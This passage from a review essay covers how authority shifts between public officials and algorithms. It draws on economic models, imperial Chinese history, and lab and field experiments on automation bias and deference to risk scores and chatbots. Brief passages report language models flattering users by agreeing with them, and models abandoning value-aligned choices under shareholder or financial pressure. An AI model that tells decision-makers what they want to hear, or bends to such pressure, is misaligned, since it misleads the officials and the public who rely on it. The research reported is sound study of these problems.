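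Even an algorithm perfectly aligned with the government's goals can lead to bad decisions if officials are afraid to contradict it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who wants what the principal wants but suffers an extra personal penalty for going against the algorithm and turning out to be wrong. One example is a judge who releases a defendant despite a high-risk warning. The penalty might be an audit or a public outcry, or it might come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more than equal gains, if the judge treats the recommended option as the baseline.

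Suppose that in a benefits office, paying a fraudulent claim causes a loss of 3 and refusing an honest one causes a loss of 1. The official should pay whenever the chance of fraud is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If he also faces a personal penalty of 4 for paying a fraudulent claim that the algorithm advised refusing, he will pay claims it advised refusing only when the chance of fraud is at most 1/(1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5%. He will therefore refuse such a claim when he thinks the claimant is 80% likely to be honest, even though he should pay it.

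In McLaughlin and Spiess's running example, the human and the algorithm each see a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the case is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, a person working alone gets 25% of cases wrong. Sensible use of the algorithm's yes-or-no advice halves that to 12.5%. Someone who never dares to contradict a "refuse" wastes their own knowledge in those cases and gets 18.75% wrong overall, losing half the benefit of the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none.

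They suggest giving the intimidating recommendation less often, or giving none when the algorithm is unsure. An official who gets no recommendation learns that the case is borderline and remains free to use what he knows. The best cut-off for advice also generally differs from the best cut-off for decisions. With costs of 3 and 1 in the running example, an algorithm deciding alone should refuse once its estimate of the risk passes 25%, whereas one that advises a fearless official should recommend refusal only above 50%. An agency that moves a tool from deciding to advising should therefore reset its threshold.

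Staff may also delegate more of their work to an AI than the agency would like. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who choose how much of a task to give to an AI and how carefully to check the result. In one version, relying on the AI carries a penalty that grows with the square of the share handed over. Workers who gain nothing from delegating do the task by hand, those with a modest gain hand over part of it, and those with a large gain hand over all of it. Workers choose according to their own gain, which need not match the institution's interest in quality, so real authority can pass to the AI without anyone in charge deciding that it should.

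A department that buys its AI also accepts choices the supplier has made. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this "stacked delegation". The department can rewrite the AI's instructions and staff can rephrase their questions, but neither can undo the supplier's training. Park gave four language models 20 business dilemmas, such as whether to halt a food line when contamination is within legal limits but rising. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times under neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholders, a financial crisis and competitors.

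One pair of models was Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after alignment training, which steers a model toward values such as honesty and safety. The model favoured the option in line with those values in 10 of the 20 dilemmas before this training and in 19 after it. Pressure then reversed that preference in 67% of tests on the earlier version and 9% on the later one. The reversal rate was 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and under 2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

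This gap is somewhat less dramatic than it looks, because the untrained model was already close to undecided and a small influence could change its choice. Most ministers would also be glad of a system that will not ship suspect food to please shareholders. But besides adding caution, training changed whose interests came first. When Park asked the two Llama versions to rank the interests at stake in a decision, the untrained version put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8%. For the trained version, the figures were 28% and 42%. If the supplier's training rules out a minister's preferred option, even a reliable system may never recommend it.

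Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat both agencies and designers as agents of the public. Every system relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the decision ought to depend on. Those who choose the proxy may prefer a cheap or convenient one because its errors mainly affect other people. They may also worry more about visible mistakes, such as releasing a defendant who reoffends, than about unnecessary detention. The same people have reasons to keep the details secret. Their fear that applicants will game the system may be sincere, but secrecy also protects the designers from scrutiny.

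Cofone and Strandburg propose that agencies start by disclosing error rates, broken down by type of mistake and by social group, which reveal little that a fraudster could use. If one type of mistake is much more common than the other, or if errors affect one group much more than others, the agency would have to justify this or disclose more. This seems a sensible first step, but someone has to measure the errors. For the British advances model, that would take a formal programme of random checks, which the department did not have in December 2025.

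Athey's minister also knows exactly how reliable and loyal everyone is. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. It shows that a principal should hand over every possible decision only if the AI's values nearly match hers, but can wisely hand over one kind of decision with a much poorer match. In its example, an adviser puts the chance of rain at 60% when it is going to rain and at 40% when it is not. The adviser is far less confident than it should be, and a principal who knows this will sometimes disagree with its choices. Yet if she has no idea about the weather, she never does worse by letting it take her bets on rain. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) adjusts the AI's authority continuously as evidence about the AI comes in. Where a statute fixes who decides, a department could adjust only the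 weight it gives to the AI's advice.

### When local knowledge can travel

AI may change whether an office should make a decision at all, as well as who within it should decide. In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that decisions should be made by the person on the spot rather than by central planners, because much useful knowledge is local, fleeting and hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, accept this reasoning but doubt that its premise about knowledge will continue to hold. If AI can turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can store and use, central control may become the better choice.

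One model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and two of its café managers. Whoever controls a café has a stronger position when the parties divide the profits, and so has more reason to invest in making the café work. As long as a manager cannot pass on her knowledge of the neighbourhood, headquarters gains nothing by controlling her café. Local control is then better, because central control would only weaken her reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes.

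Once the knowledge can be transferred, headquarters can hold both the knowledge and the ovens, and it can coordinate the cafés. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let a be the share of that effort's value she could realise without headquarters. Central control is certain to be better if λ > 1 + 3a. If a is 0.2, for example, this condition is met when coordination makes her effort worth more than 1.6 times as much. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central control can also be better below that figure.

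Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. If it can process information from only K of N sites, the condition becomes λ > (N/K)(1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With ten sites and a still at 0.2, λ must exceed 2.49 if headquarters can process information from five sites, and 1.24 if it can do so for all ten. AI therefore favours the centre both by making knowledge portable and by increasing how much of it headquarters can process.

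Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest cases predate today's AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give out samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop stocked. These cases show that firms will centralise when information allows it, but they are weak evidence of how far AI will extend the pattern.

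The part of this argument about incentives to invest applies poorly to government, because local benefit offices do not bargain over profits or own their buildings. The part about information applies better. An experienced caseworker may know that a certain employer always reports wages late, and that knowledge gives her some real authority over the cases it affects. If a national model can detect the same pattern in payment records, the centre no longer needs to ask her. But the centre then depends on those records being right, and welfare staff cannot correct employers' wage data.

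Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention several factors that favour decentralisation. Rare cases leave little data to learn from, some decisions need a quick local response, and the law may require a human to decide. A good model can also give a small office expertise that only headquarters used to have. They still expect centralisation overall, and they warn that it can weaken people's incentives to build skills. If caseworkers stop learning about their area because the knowledge no longer gives them any say, the centre may eventually run short of new local knowledge to codify.

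### Whether an algorithm can hold authority

Athey and colleagues write as though an AI could hold a decision right, much as an official does, though this may be only a convenient way of speaking. Others argue that only people can hold authority, and that the people who built or deployed an algorithm really make the decisions it appears to make.

Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, defend treating algorithms as agents. They agree that an algorithm has no interests or preferences in the human sense. But they argue that the principal-agent framework is still useful because designers build an algorithm to pursue an objective, and its choices can depart from what the user wants, either by accident or because the designer put commercial interests first. They also see an advantage over civil servants, whose minds can't be inspected,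 in that an auditor can in principle read an algorithm's code and data. This could settle what a simple system is pursuing, but deep learning systems are too complex for an auditor to learn much this way.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that algorithmic intermediaries such as search engines and social media actively shape relations between people. A footnote, however, reduces any relation between a person and a bot to relations with the people who design or deploy it, though it adds that generative AI may one day change this. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, takes a similar view of AI agents in companies. Shariff argues that office politics continues after a company introduces agents, but the leverage moves to whoever sets an agent's objective and permissions.

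Much of the disagreement is about what control requires. If control only requires that the outcome follow the system's output, a fraud model has real authority over every case it settles. If control requires knowing enough to direct the work, as Weber thought, the model has none. In that case its designers may also have less than they seem to, because they chose the data and the cut-off but may not know how a particular claim will be decided.

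The view that only people hold authority seems the better one for a scoring model, because somebody chose the cut-off and could change it. That may be the department, as with the British advances model, or a supplier whose training of the model the department cannot alter, as in Park's tests. The people who configure a model are often several groups with different aims. The view is harder to apply to an AI agent that carries out a long task, because its designers set the goal and the permissions but do not choose the steps.

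### The Chancellor Trap

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) focuses more on the ruler who loses control than on who gains it. Niu argues that when rulers cannot check the information they receive, they keep the right to decide, but the power to govern passes to whoever prepares that information. Niu starts from three episodes in imperial China.

At the Qin court, according to the historian Sima Qian, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. After that, nobody could safely tell the emperor the truth. Under the Tang, court eunuchs at first carried military messages and later decided which reports reached the emperor first. A famine report that arrived after the emperor had approved a campaign could not affect the decision. The first Ming emperor abolished the chief minister's post in 1380 to keep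 all power for himself, and then could not cope with the paperwork. Secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each document, and emperors mostly approved the drafts in red ink.

Niu finds a modern counterpart for each case. Training on human approval can make a language model agree with its user, so a minister hears what she already thinks. A search tool that selects a handful of documents determines what she will read. A fluent draft is easier to sign than to check, because checking it means returning to the sources and redoing the work. The Ming case is the closest to Aghion and Tirole's rubber-stamping. It is also a useful warning, because the emperor took more formal authority for himself and lost real authority as a result.

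Niu also looks for evidence of the trap in data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. If digital administration absorbs failures before the public sees them, countries that put more services online should record fewer AI incidents. A rise of 0.1 in a UN index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, goes with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that a public database lists any AI incident for that country and year, but the estimate is not statistically significant at the 5% level. A second method gives a significant result but uses only six countries. Once incidents do become public, Niu finds no clear link between online services and their number.

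These figures are weak support for the theory. Niu concedes that the quiet countries may be safer, and the data fit both explanations. The measures also match the argument poorly. The index of online services does not record whether ministers can check what their staff or software send them, and the list of AI incidents is not limited to government failures.

The historical comparison is also limited, because Zhao Gao wanted power for himself and frightened people to get it, whereas a ranking algorithm has no motives, although its supplier might. Losing control may not hurt the ruler either. In both Aghion and Tirole's model and Dessein's, she can do well by leaving decisions to agents who know more than she does and want roughly what she wants. Niu's trap therefore does the most harm when their goals differ from hers and nobody can tell.

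Software should also be easier to check than an imperial court. A department that has kept its records can rerun last year's cases with a different cut-off or search tool and see which decisions change, if its supplier contract allows this. An emperor could not have the secretariat prepare last year's documents again under a different chief secretary.

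## Laboratory and survey experiments on advice and the right to decide

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the minister delegates a decision whenever that serves her better. Researchers have tested whether real people do the same, and how far a recommendation sways someone who keeps the right to decide. Experiments suit both questions because researchers know which choice pays best and which advice is wrong, and random assignment lets them measure causal influence.

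### A card game about authority

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned the model into a computer game and ran it mainly with students in Zurich. Each round pairs a principal with a new agent and shows them 36 cards. One lies face up and pays each player 10 points. Of the other 35, one is the principal's favourite, one is the agent's favourite, and 33 pay nothing, so picking one of these at random is worse than taking the face-up card.

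In each round, the principal first decides whether to keep the right to pick the card or give it to the agent. Both players then privately choose an effort from 0 to 100, which is their percentage chance of learning what every card is worth. An effort of e costs 25(e/100)² points, which rises from almost nothing for a little effort to 25 for certainty. The player without the right then recommends a card, and the player who holds the right picks one.

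A player always earns 40 points from their own favourite. Fehr and colleagues set the level of congruence by changing how many points the player earns from the other player's favourite.

| Principal's points from agent's favourite | Agent's points from principal's favourite | Better choice for principal in the model | How often principals delegated | Principal's average earnings when keeping authority | Principal's average earnings when delegating |
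|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | Keep | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | Keep | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | Delegate | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | Delegate | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

Once players held the right to decide, they used it much as the model predicts. Principals who had kept it and knew the cards always picked their own favourite. Those who did not know the cards followed the agent's recommendation 94% of the time, which is the rubber-stamping Aghion and Tirole describe.

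Principals were reluctant to give up the right to decide. In the last two games, those who delegated earned 30% and 45% more than those who didn't, yet most principals kept control. Low expectations of the agents do not explain this. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they thought the agent would work, and in the last game, 92% of decisions to keep authority came from principals who, by their own estimates, would have earned more by delegating. Practice helped only a little. In a version with 50 rounds and a bigger reward for delegating, principals delegated only 56.5% of the time in the second half.

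Part of the reason seems to be that people dislike being overruled. A principal who has delegated may find her favourite card and then see the agent choose his own. Finding the card makes no difference to her earnings, but principals who had just been overruled in this way were much less likely to delegate in the next round. In a further version, principals who delegated could neither search nor recommend, so no agent could overrule them. Principals in this version delegated in 67% of rounds, against 41% in a comparable version where agents could overrule them, even though delegating paid better when agents could do so. Fehr and colleagues attribute this to regret, since a principal who finds her card knows that she could have had it by keeping control.

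*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measures what the right to decide is worth to people apart from the money it brings. A principal first states the lowest effort from the agent at which she would delegate the decision. At that effort, keeping the decision and delegating it are equally attractive to her, and each amounts to a lottery over payoffs. Later she values the same two lotteries with no decision to make or delegate. If she values the delegation lottery more highly, the difference is what she was willing to give up to keep the decision. Most participants put a positive value on the right itself.

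A minister might therefore hold on to a decision that her department would make better. She might even do so more readily than the students did, because they paid for control out of their own earnings, while the public bears much of the loss when a minister won't delegate. Every agent in these games was human, so the results don't show whether people mind being overruled by software as much as by another person.

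### What subordinates did without authority

In the last game in the table, the model predicts that an agent will choose an effort of 35 if the principal keeps control and 55 if the agent has it. Agents actually chose about 17 and 65. Half of their choices as subordinates were zero, although the first five units of effort cost only 0.06 points. In the other games, between 28.5% and 49.4% of subordinates' choices were zero. Losing the right to decide seems to have discouraged a large minority of people from making any effort.

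The amount of checking that agents expected mattered much less. The model predicts that an agent will add six units of effort for every ten by which he expects the principal to search less, but agents in the experiment added only 1.6. This casts doubt on the idea that overloading a minister encourages her officials to take initiative. If officials behave like these students, overloading her would do little, and she would have to give them the decision. However, the estimate compares agents who happened to hold different expectations, so it is weaker evidence than the estimated effect of authority itself.

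### Following advice against the evidence

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias and selective adherence, the tendency to follow a system's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

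In the first experiment, the 605 participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, gave the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and this effect was about the same for algorithmic and human advice.

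The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not favour the algorithm either, but this time there was no sign of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. That is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the second in both participants and timing, so these officials may have been less prone to stereotyping all along.

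The null result on automation bias is also narrow, showing only that people deferred to an algorithm no more than to an expert. The result would have been the same if both had strongly influenced them. Testing whether people follow a system against the evidence requires a comparison group that gets no advice.

In *'Just like I thought'*, Dutch police officers showed a form of selective adherence when working with a realistic mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers would often agree with such a system, but it would have little effect on their decisions. Officers like these could catch faulty advice, but even a fair system would struggle to correct their prejudices.

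Preferring advice that fits one's own view can be reasonable, because an officer with good reasons for a judgment also has good reasons to doubt a system that contradicts it. Varying the teacher's ethnicity is therefore a cleaner test of bias, since a stereotype is not a good reason to believe a prediction.

### How a score changes what people care about

A risk score can change a decision by changing what people believe about the risk, or by changing how much the risk matters to them. Agencies usually want only the first effect, because it is a policy choice how much risk to accept to keep people out of jail or to lend to poor households.

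To separate the two, Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, recruited 2,140 members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. About half considered criminal defendants awaiting trial in the United States, whom a court can release or detain. The rest considered applications for government home improvement loans. Within each group, some people saw an algorithm's risk score, given as a percentage with no recommended decision, and some did not. Some predicted the risk in each case, while others decided what to do about it.

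Green and Chen used the average prediction for each case to estimate how risky the deciders thought it was. They kept the two tasks apart because asking a decider about risk would have drawn attention to risk whether or not a score was on the screen.

In the loans task, the score lowered the average predicted chance of default from 38.5% to 24.3% and made predictions more accurate. Yet the rejection rate barely changed, from 22.1% to 23.1%. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it. Green and Chen estimated by simulation that the rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only people's beliefs. It was 23.2%, and they attribute the 8.3 percentage point difference to greater caution.

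In the bail task, people who saw the score reacted more sharply to differences in risk. The chance of detention fell by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and rose by 8.7 points for one at 60%. Detention fell overall, but more for white defendants than for Black ones. In the simulation, the change in how people weighed risk widened the racial gap in detention from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

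Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen a score were less likely than the others to say that decisions should depend on risk. An official affected in the same way could sincerely say that the score was only background information.

The loans result has another possible explanation. Only the people who made predictions earned a bonus for accuracy. The people who made decisions may therefore have paid less attention to the score and gone on believing that the applicants were risky, in which case Green and Chen would have mistaken that belief for caution. This seems less likely for bail, where decisions did shift when people saw the score.

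The participants were also not judges or loan officers, and the score may have had more effect on people with no settled view of how to weigh risk. But Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges sentenced fictional defendants. A risk score made the judges more likely to jail a defendant of low socioeconomic status and less likely to jail one of high status. The experiment shows that professionals respond to scores, but it doesn't show whether the score changed their beliefs or their priorities. In an earlier paper, *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen found that people were bad at assessing the quality of a risk score and responded to scores in racially biased ways.

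Participants in the loans task had no recommendation to contradict and faced no penalty for being wrong, so McLaughlin and Spiess's model does not readily explain the extra caution. If Green and Chen's interpretation is right, just showing officials a number can alter a policy they have the formal authority to apply, even though nobody has decided to change it.

### Advice from a chatbot

Most of these experiments used a score or a prediction. A language model can instead directly answer the question an official is working on. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested the effect of such answers on 125 staff of nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The staff help people apply for benefits, but government officials decide the claims.

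Between May and July 2025, each adviser took a 45-question test on California's food assistance programme. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status. Thirty-one advisers worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside every question. The researchers wrote correct and incorrect suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

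| Accuracy of chatbot | Advisers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 76.3% |

The questions were hard, and random guessing would have scored 20–25%. Even a mediocre chatbot helped advisers on average, but on the questions that unaided advisers found easiest, an incorrect suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Many advisers therefore gave wrong answers to questions that similar people usually got right without help. This is better evidence of automation bias than the Dutch experiments provided, because this study included people who received no advice.

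The same advisers also rejected a lot of good advice. On the hardest questions, unaided advisers got 22% right. Those with a perfect chatbot got 65% right, although copying its answers would have given them 100%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Even with a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time, advisers must have departed from its suggestions on roughly a fifth of questions. With a perfect chatbot every override was a mistake, but an agency that saw only the override rate might be pleased that its staff were thinking for themselves.

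People therefore follow wrong advice from chatbots, as they do from older tools, and are also poor at judging when to depart from good advice. The results for the most accurate chatbots are the most relevant to newer models, and they suggest that better models alone will not correct this poor judgement. The experiment provides less evidence on selective adherence, because Gosciak and colleagues did not record what each adviser would have answered without the suggestion. Officials who decide claims also have more training on this programme than the advisers, so they might spot more of the errors, or they might be too confident to accept help.

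### Trust and control among citizens

Citizens are the principals at the top of the chain of delegation, and they rarely see how an agency reaches a decision. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) studied how descriptions of government AI affect citizens' trust and sense of control. They recruited 1,201 people in the UK, matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three short descriptions, covering tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions.

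In some descriptions, human officials did the work, while in others AI handled routine tasks, with clear benefits. The remaining descriptions kept those benefits but added a problem: the state could no longer manage without the AI, nobody could properly challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

When people read only about the benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, a moderate standardised effect of 0.36. Their sense of losing control also rose, by 0.36 points from a starting level of 4.14 on a seven-point scale (a standardised effect of 0.25). Wuttke and colleagues had preregistered a prediction about trust but none about how the benefits-only text would affect control, so the result for control is more exploratory, although it appeared in all three policy areas.

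Adding a problem had much larger effects. Perceived loss of control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, with standardised effects of 0.84 to 0.89, and trust fell below its level for human officials. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of these readers wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which a government may win support through efficiency and lose it once people understand what it has given up.

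The design probably overstates how much of this is due to AI. No version described human officials whose decisions were opaque or impossible to challenge, and readers might have disliked such officials just as much. The experiment also measured how people felt after reading a few paragraphs, which is weak evidence about whether they had more control before.

### Work outside the laboratory

An experiment can isolate the effect of advice partly because it leaves out the rest of the job. Participants in Green and Chen's study spent about 19 minutes on it, and their decisions did not affect whether anyone went to jail. In Fehr's card game, players changed partners every round, so a principal could not build a reputation for not interfering with her agent. The Los Angeles advisers saw a suggestion with every question, whether or not they wanted one. Staff with a real chatbot have to choose to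 consult it, and Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that staff in a 14-week pilot in the same city tended to do so less over time. Real staff may also ignore much of what they are shown. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed child welfare workers' discussions and found that they disregarded risk scores in the middle of the range.

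Workload is especially hard to reproduce in a short test. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* (2026) explores it by simulating a welfare office in which AI agents built on four open-source language models review the cases, while equations track their attention and trust in the advice. This is an inexpensive way to work out how a heavy caseload might lead reviewers to approve advice without checking it. But the result depends on those equations, and language models do not tire, so the simulation is not evidence about how people behave.

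A heavy caseload would probably make officials rely more on advice, because checking it takes time they don't have. The effect of career worries is harder to predict, since an official may fear blame for overriding a system that turns out to be right or for following one that turns out to be wrong. Automation bias can occur without either pressure, though, because the Los Angeles advisers followed bad suggestions in a test where no client could lose a benefit.

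## Field experiments inside public agencies

Researchers have run a few randomised trials in working agencies, where officials have real caseloads, answer to supervisors and make decisions that affect other people. The trials in Punjab and Peru changed who held the right to decide. Those in Switzerland and the United States left that right with officials and changed only whether they saw a prediction.

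### Moving the right to decide

*The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of Aghion and Tirole's question in government, although it involves no algorithm. It reports a trial, run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, of 600 procurement officers, who buy supplies for public offices and need a monitor's approval for their purchases. Some officers were given more autonomy from their monitors, others performance pay, and others both, while the rest received neither.

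Autonomy alone lowered the prices officers paid by 9%, with no loss of quality, even though less supervision could have let them overpay out of laziness or corruption. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect overall and lowered prices only where the monitor did not cause such delays.

A likely reason is that a bonus can only improve what the officer controls. A supplier who expects to wait months for payment will charge more, however hard the officer bargains. Autonomy removes some of the delay, which a bonus cannot do. If the monitor is prompt, the price depends more on the officer's own efforts, and a bonus gives him a reason to bargain harder.

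In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal checks the agent's work herself, so the checking serves her goals. Punjab's monitors are agents too, and a monitor who holds up approvals serves the government poorly. The government can therefore gain by moving authority from the monitor to the officer, even if it doesn't fully trust the officer. The lower prices do not prove that officers worked harder, because fewer delays alone could have lowered prices.

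In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) studied a trial in Peru in which an algorithm replaced managers' choices about which legal analyst gets which case. The managers are team leaders in a unit of OEFA, the national agency that enforces environmental law, and their analysts prepare sanctions against companies. The unit has nine months from notifying a company of the charges to finish a case, or twelve with an extension, after which the case expires. In 2023 it had a large backlog and hired dozens of temporary analysts to help clear it.

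The algorithm first randomly assigned each economic sector's cases to that sector's analysts in roughly equal numbers. It then scheduled the cases each analyst had time for, using the agency's estimates of how long each type takes. It did this 100 times, and OEFA used the version expected to close the most cases by the end of the year.

The final sample had 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. A random draw assigned 56 analysts to receive the algorithm's lists. For the other 39, OEFA erased the algorithm's assignments and let managers divide the same pool of cases. Managers had full discretion over one group and officially none over the other, although about 6% of cases later moved to a different analyst. No manager received the algorithm's list as a suggestion to accept or change, so the trial does not show how managers would use it as advice.

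Analysts whose managers assigned their cases had finished 44% of them by the end of 2023, compared with 38% for analysts given the algorithm's lists. After adjusting for differences between the cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that using the algorithm lowered the share of cases finished by 5 percentage points. This is only modest evidence against the algorithm, because a test that repeatedly reshuffled analysts between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.07, and the estimate was slightly smaller and much less certain without the full adjustment. OEFA also dropped seven of the 46 lists meant for the managers' group but only two of the 58 meant for the algorithm's, which may have skewed the comparison, though the remaining groups looked similar. Among cases that got far enough to measure, fines and appeals did not clearly differ between the groups.

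The most likely explanation is that managers knew who could handle a difficult case. In the managers' group, experienced analysts' cases were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than less experienced analysts' cases. Under the algorithm, the difference was only 3 points. Most of the shortfall in finished cases came from complex ones, although this result is also statistically weak.

This fits Hayek's argument about local knowledge. Managers had seen how well their analysts wrote and how they coped with deadlines, and the algorithm's data included neither. But some of the missing information was ordinary. OEFA had records of its analysts' experience that the algorithm did not use, and it ran the algorithm before hiring 34 of the analysts. A better design might close some of the gap.

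The trial may also have overstated how well managers usually perform. Because the algorithm handled more than half of the analysts, managers were less overloaded and could match each remaining analyst to cases more carefully.

OEFA separately tested displaying the algorithm's suggested completion dates, which were optional, on randomly selected cases. Cases with a date were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish on time. The gain was about 5 points for manager-assigned cases and close to zero for algorithm-assigned ones. Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that the dates help when managers keep their discretion, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Analysts may also have put dated cases ahead of undated ones without getting more done overall.

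The right to assign cases had moved from team leaders to the centre of the agency, not to the algorithm. OEFA had set the limits on each analyst's workload and chosen one of the 100 versions.

### Extra help for cases that look easy

Caseworkers at the public employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg have a good deal of discretion over how often to meet a job seeker, how many applications to require, when to impose a sanction and which programmes to offer. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, tested what caseworkers do when software predicts how long each job seeker will be unemployed. The service wanted caseworkers to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early.

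At the first meeting with a job seeker, the caseworker recorded details such as the person's motivation and the quality of their applications, and estimated how long they would take to find work. The software then showed its own prediction for a random half of each caseworker's cases and hid it for the rest. Since each caseworker handled both kinds of case, differences between strict and lenient caseworkers cannot explain the results. The sample covers 3,183 people who registered between October 2013 and February 2014, and 86 caseworkers.

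| Predicted time to find work | Effect of showing the prediction on chance of a second meeting within 30 days | Effect on chance of leaving unemployment for a job within 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | +5.9 points | +6.6 points |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.1 points | −0.8 points |
| Over 180 days | −1.5 points | −0.7 points |
| All cases | +0.9 points | +1.5 points |

The service's official guidelines recommended a meeting at least every two months for the most employable people and once or twice a month for those with slight obstacles. Caseworkers did roughly the opposite, giving more early meetings to people who were expected to find work soon and no more to those supposedly at risk. The average effects were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sanctions, programme places and application requirements hardly changed, and people who left unemployment sooner did not end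 up in worse-paid jobs.

Arni and Körtner attribute the shift to fear of blame. Supervisors track how quickly clients leave unemployment and discuss the figures with caseworkers, often informally. Normally, when a client stays unemployed for a long time, the supervisor can't easily tell whether the case was difficult or the caseworker was careless. But if the software predicted 60 days and the client is still unemployed after 200, the caseworker looks responsible.

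In their model, a supervisor expects a case to end within κp days, where p is the predicted duration and κ is how much slack the supervisor allows. Suppose the caseworker expects the client to need b days without extra help. To expect to meet the supervisor's deadline, the caseworker must shorten that time by a fraction

e = 1 − κp/b.

If κ is 1 and b is 100 days, a prediction of 80 days requires a 20% reduction, while a prediction of 100 days or more requires none. A prediction of 10 days requires a 90% reduction, and a caseworker who thinks this is hopeless has little reason to try. Fear of blame should therefore have the most effect when the prediction is demanding but achievable. This fits the data, since the chance of an early second meeting rose most, by about 13 percentage points, when both the software and the caseworker expected a quick return to work.

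When the predictions were hidden, caseworkers did not hold more early meetings with people they themselves expected to find work quickly. This is evidence against the more familiar explanation of cream-skimming, in which officials concentrate on easy clients to improve their results. Caseworkers who were cream-skimming would have favored those people without the software too.

Fear of blame is a plausible explanation, but it is untested because it assumes that supervisors see the predictions, and the trial did not vary whether they did. A follow-up could show some predictions only to the caseworker. If the extra meetings disappeared in those cases, fear of blame would be a much stronger explanation.

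The Swiss software could affect decisions by giving supervisors a standard for judging the result. This pressure differs from the penalty for contradicting a recommendation in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, because the software recommended nothing and a caseworker could not override it in any ordinary sense.

The predictions were also very poor. They explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. When caseworkers could not see the predictions, people predicted to be unemployed for a short time were no more likely to find a job within three months than people predicted to be unemployed for 91 to 180 days. The caseworkers were therefore giving extra help to people labelled easy cases, whether or not their cases were easy.

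When caseworkers could see the predictions, a gap of about 7 points opened between these two groups. The extra help seems to have made the predictions partly come true. An agency that checked the software only on cases where caseworkers had seen its output would therefore overestimate its accuracy. To find the error, it would need a group whose predictions caseworkers couldn't see, like the one in this trial.

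Caseworkers also had some influence over the software, because it relied on a questionnaire that they filled in. They found the questionnaire slow and repetitive, and most refused to complete it at first. They complied more after supervisors made it almost compulsory, but still submitted some entries late or not at all.

### Better choices without following the score

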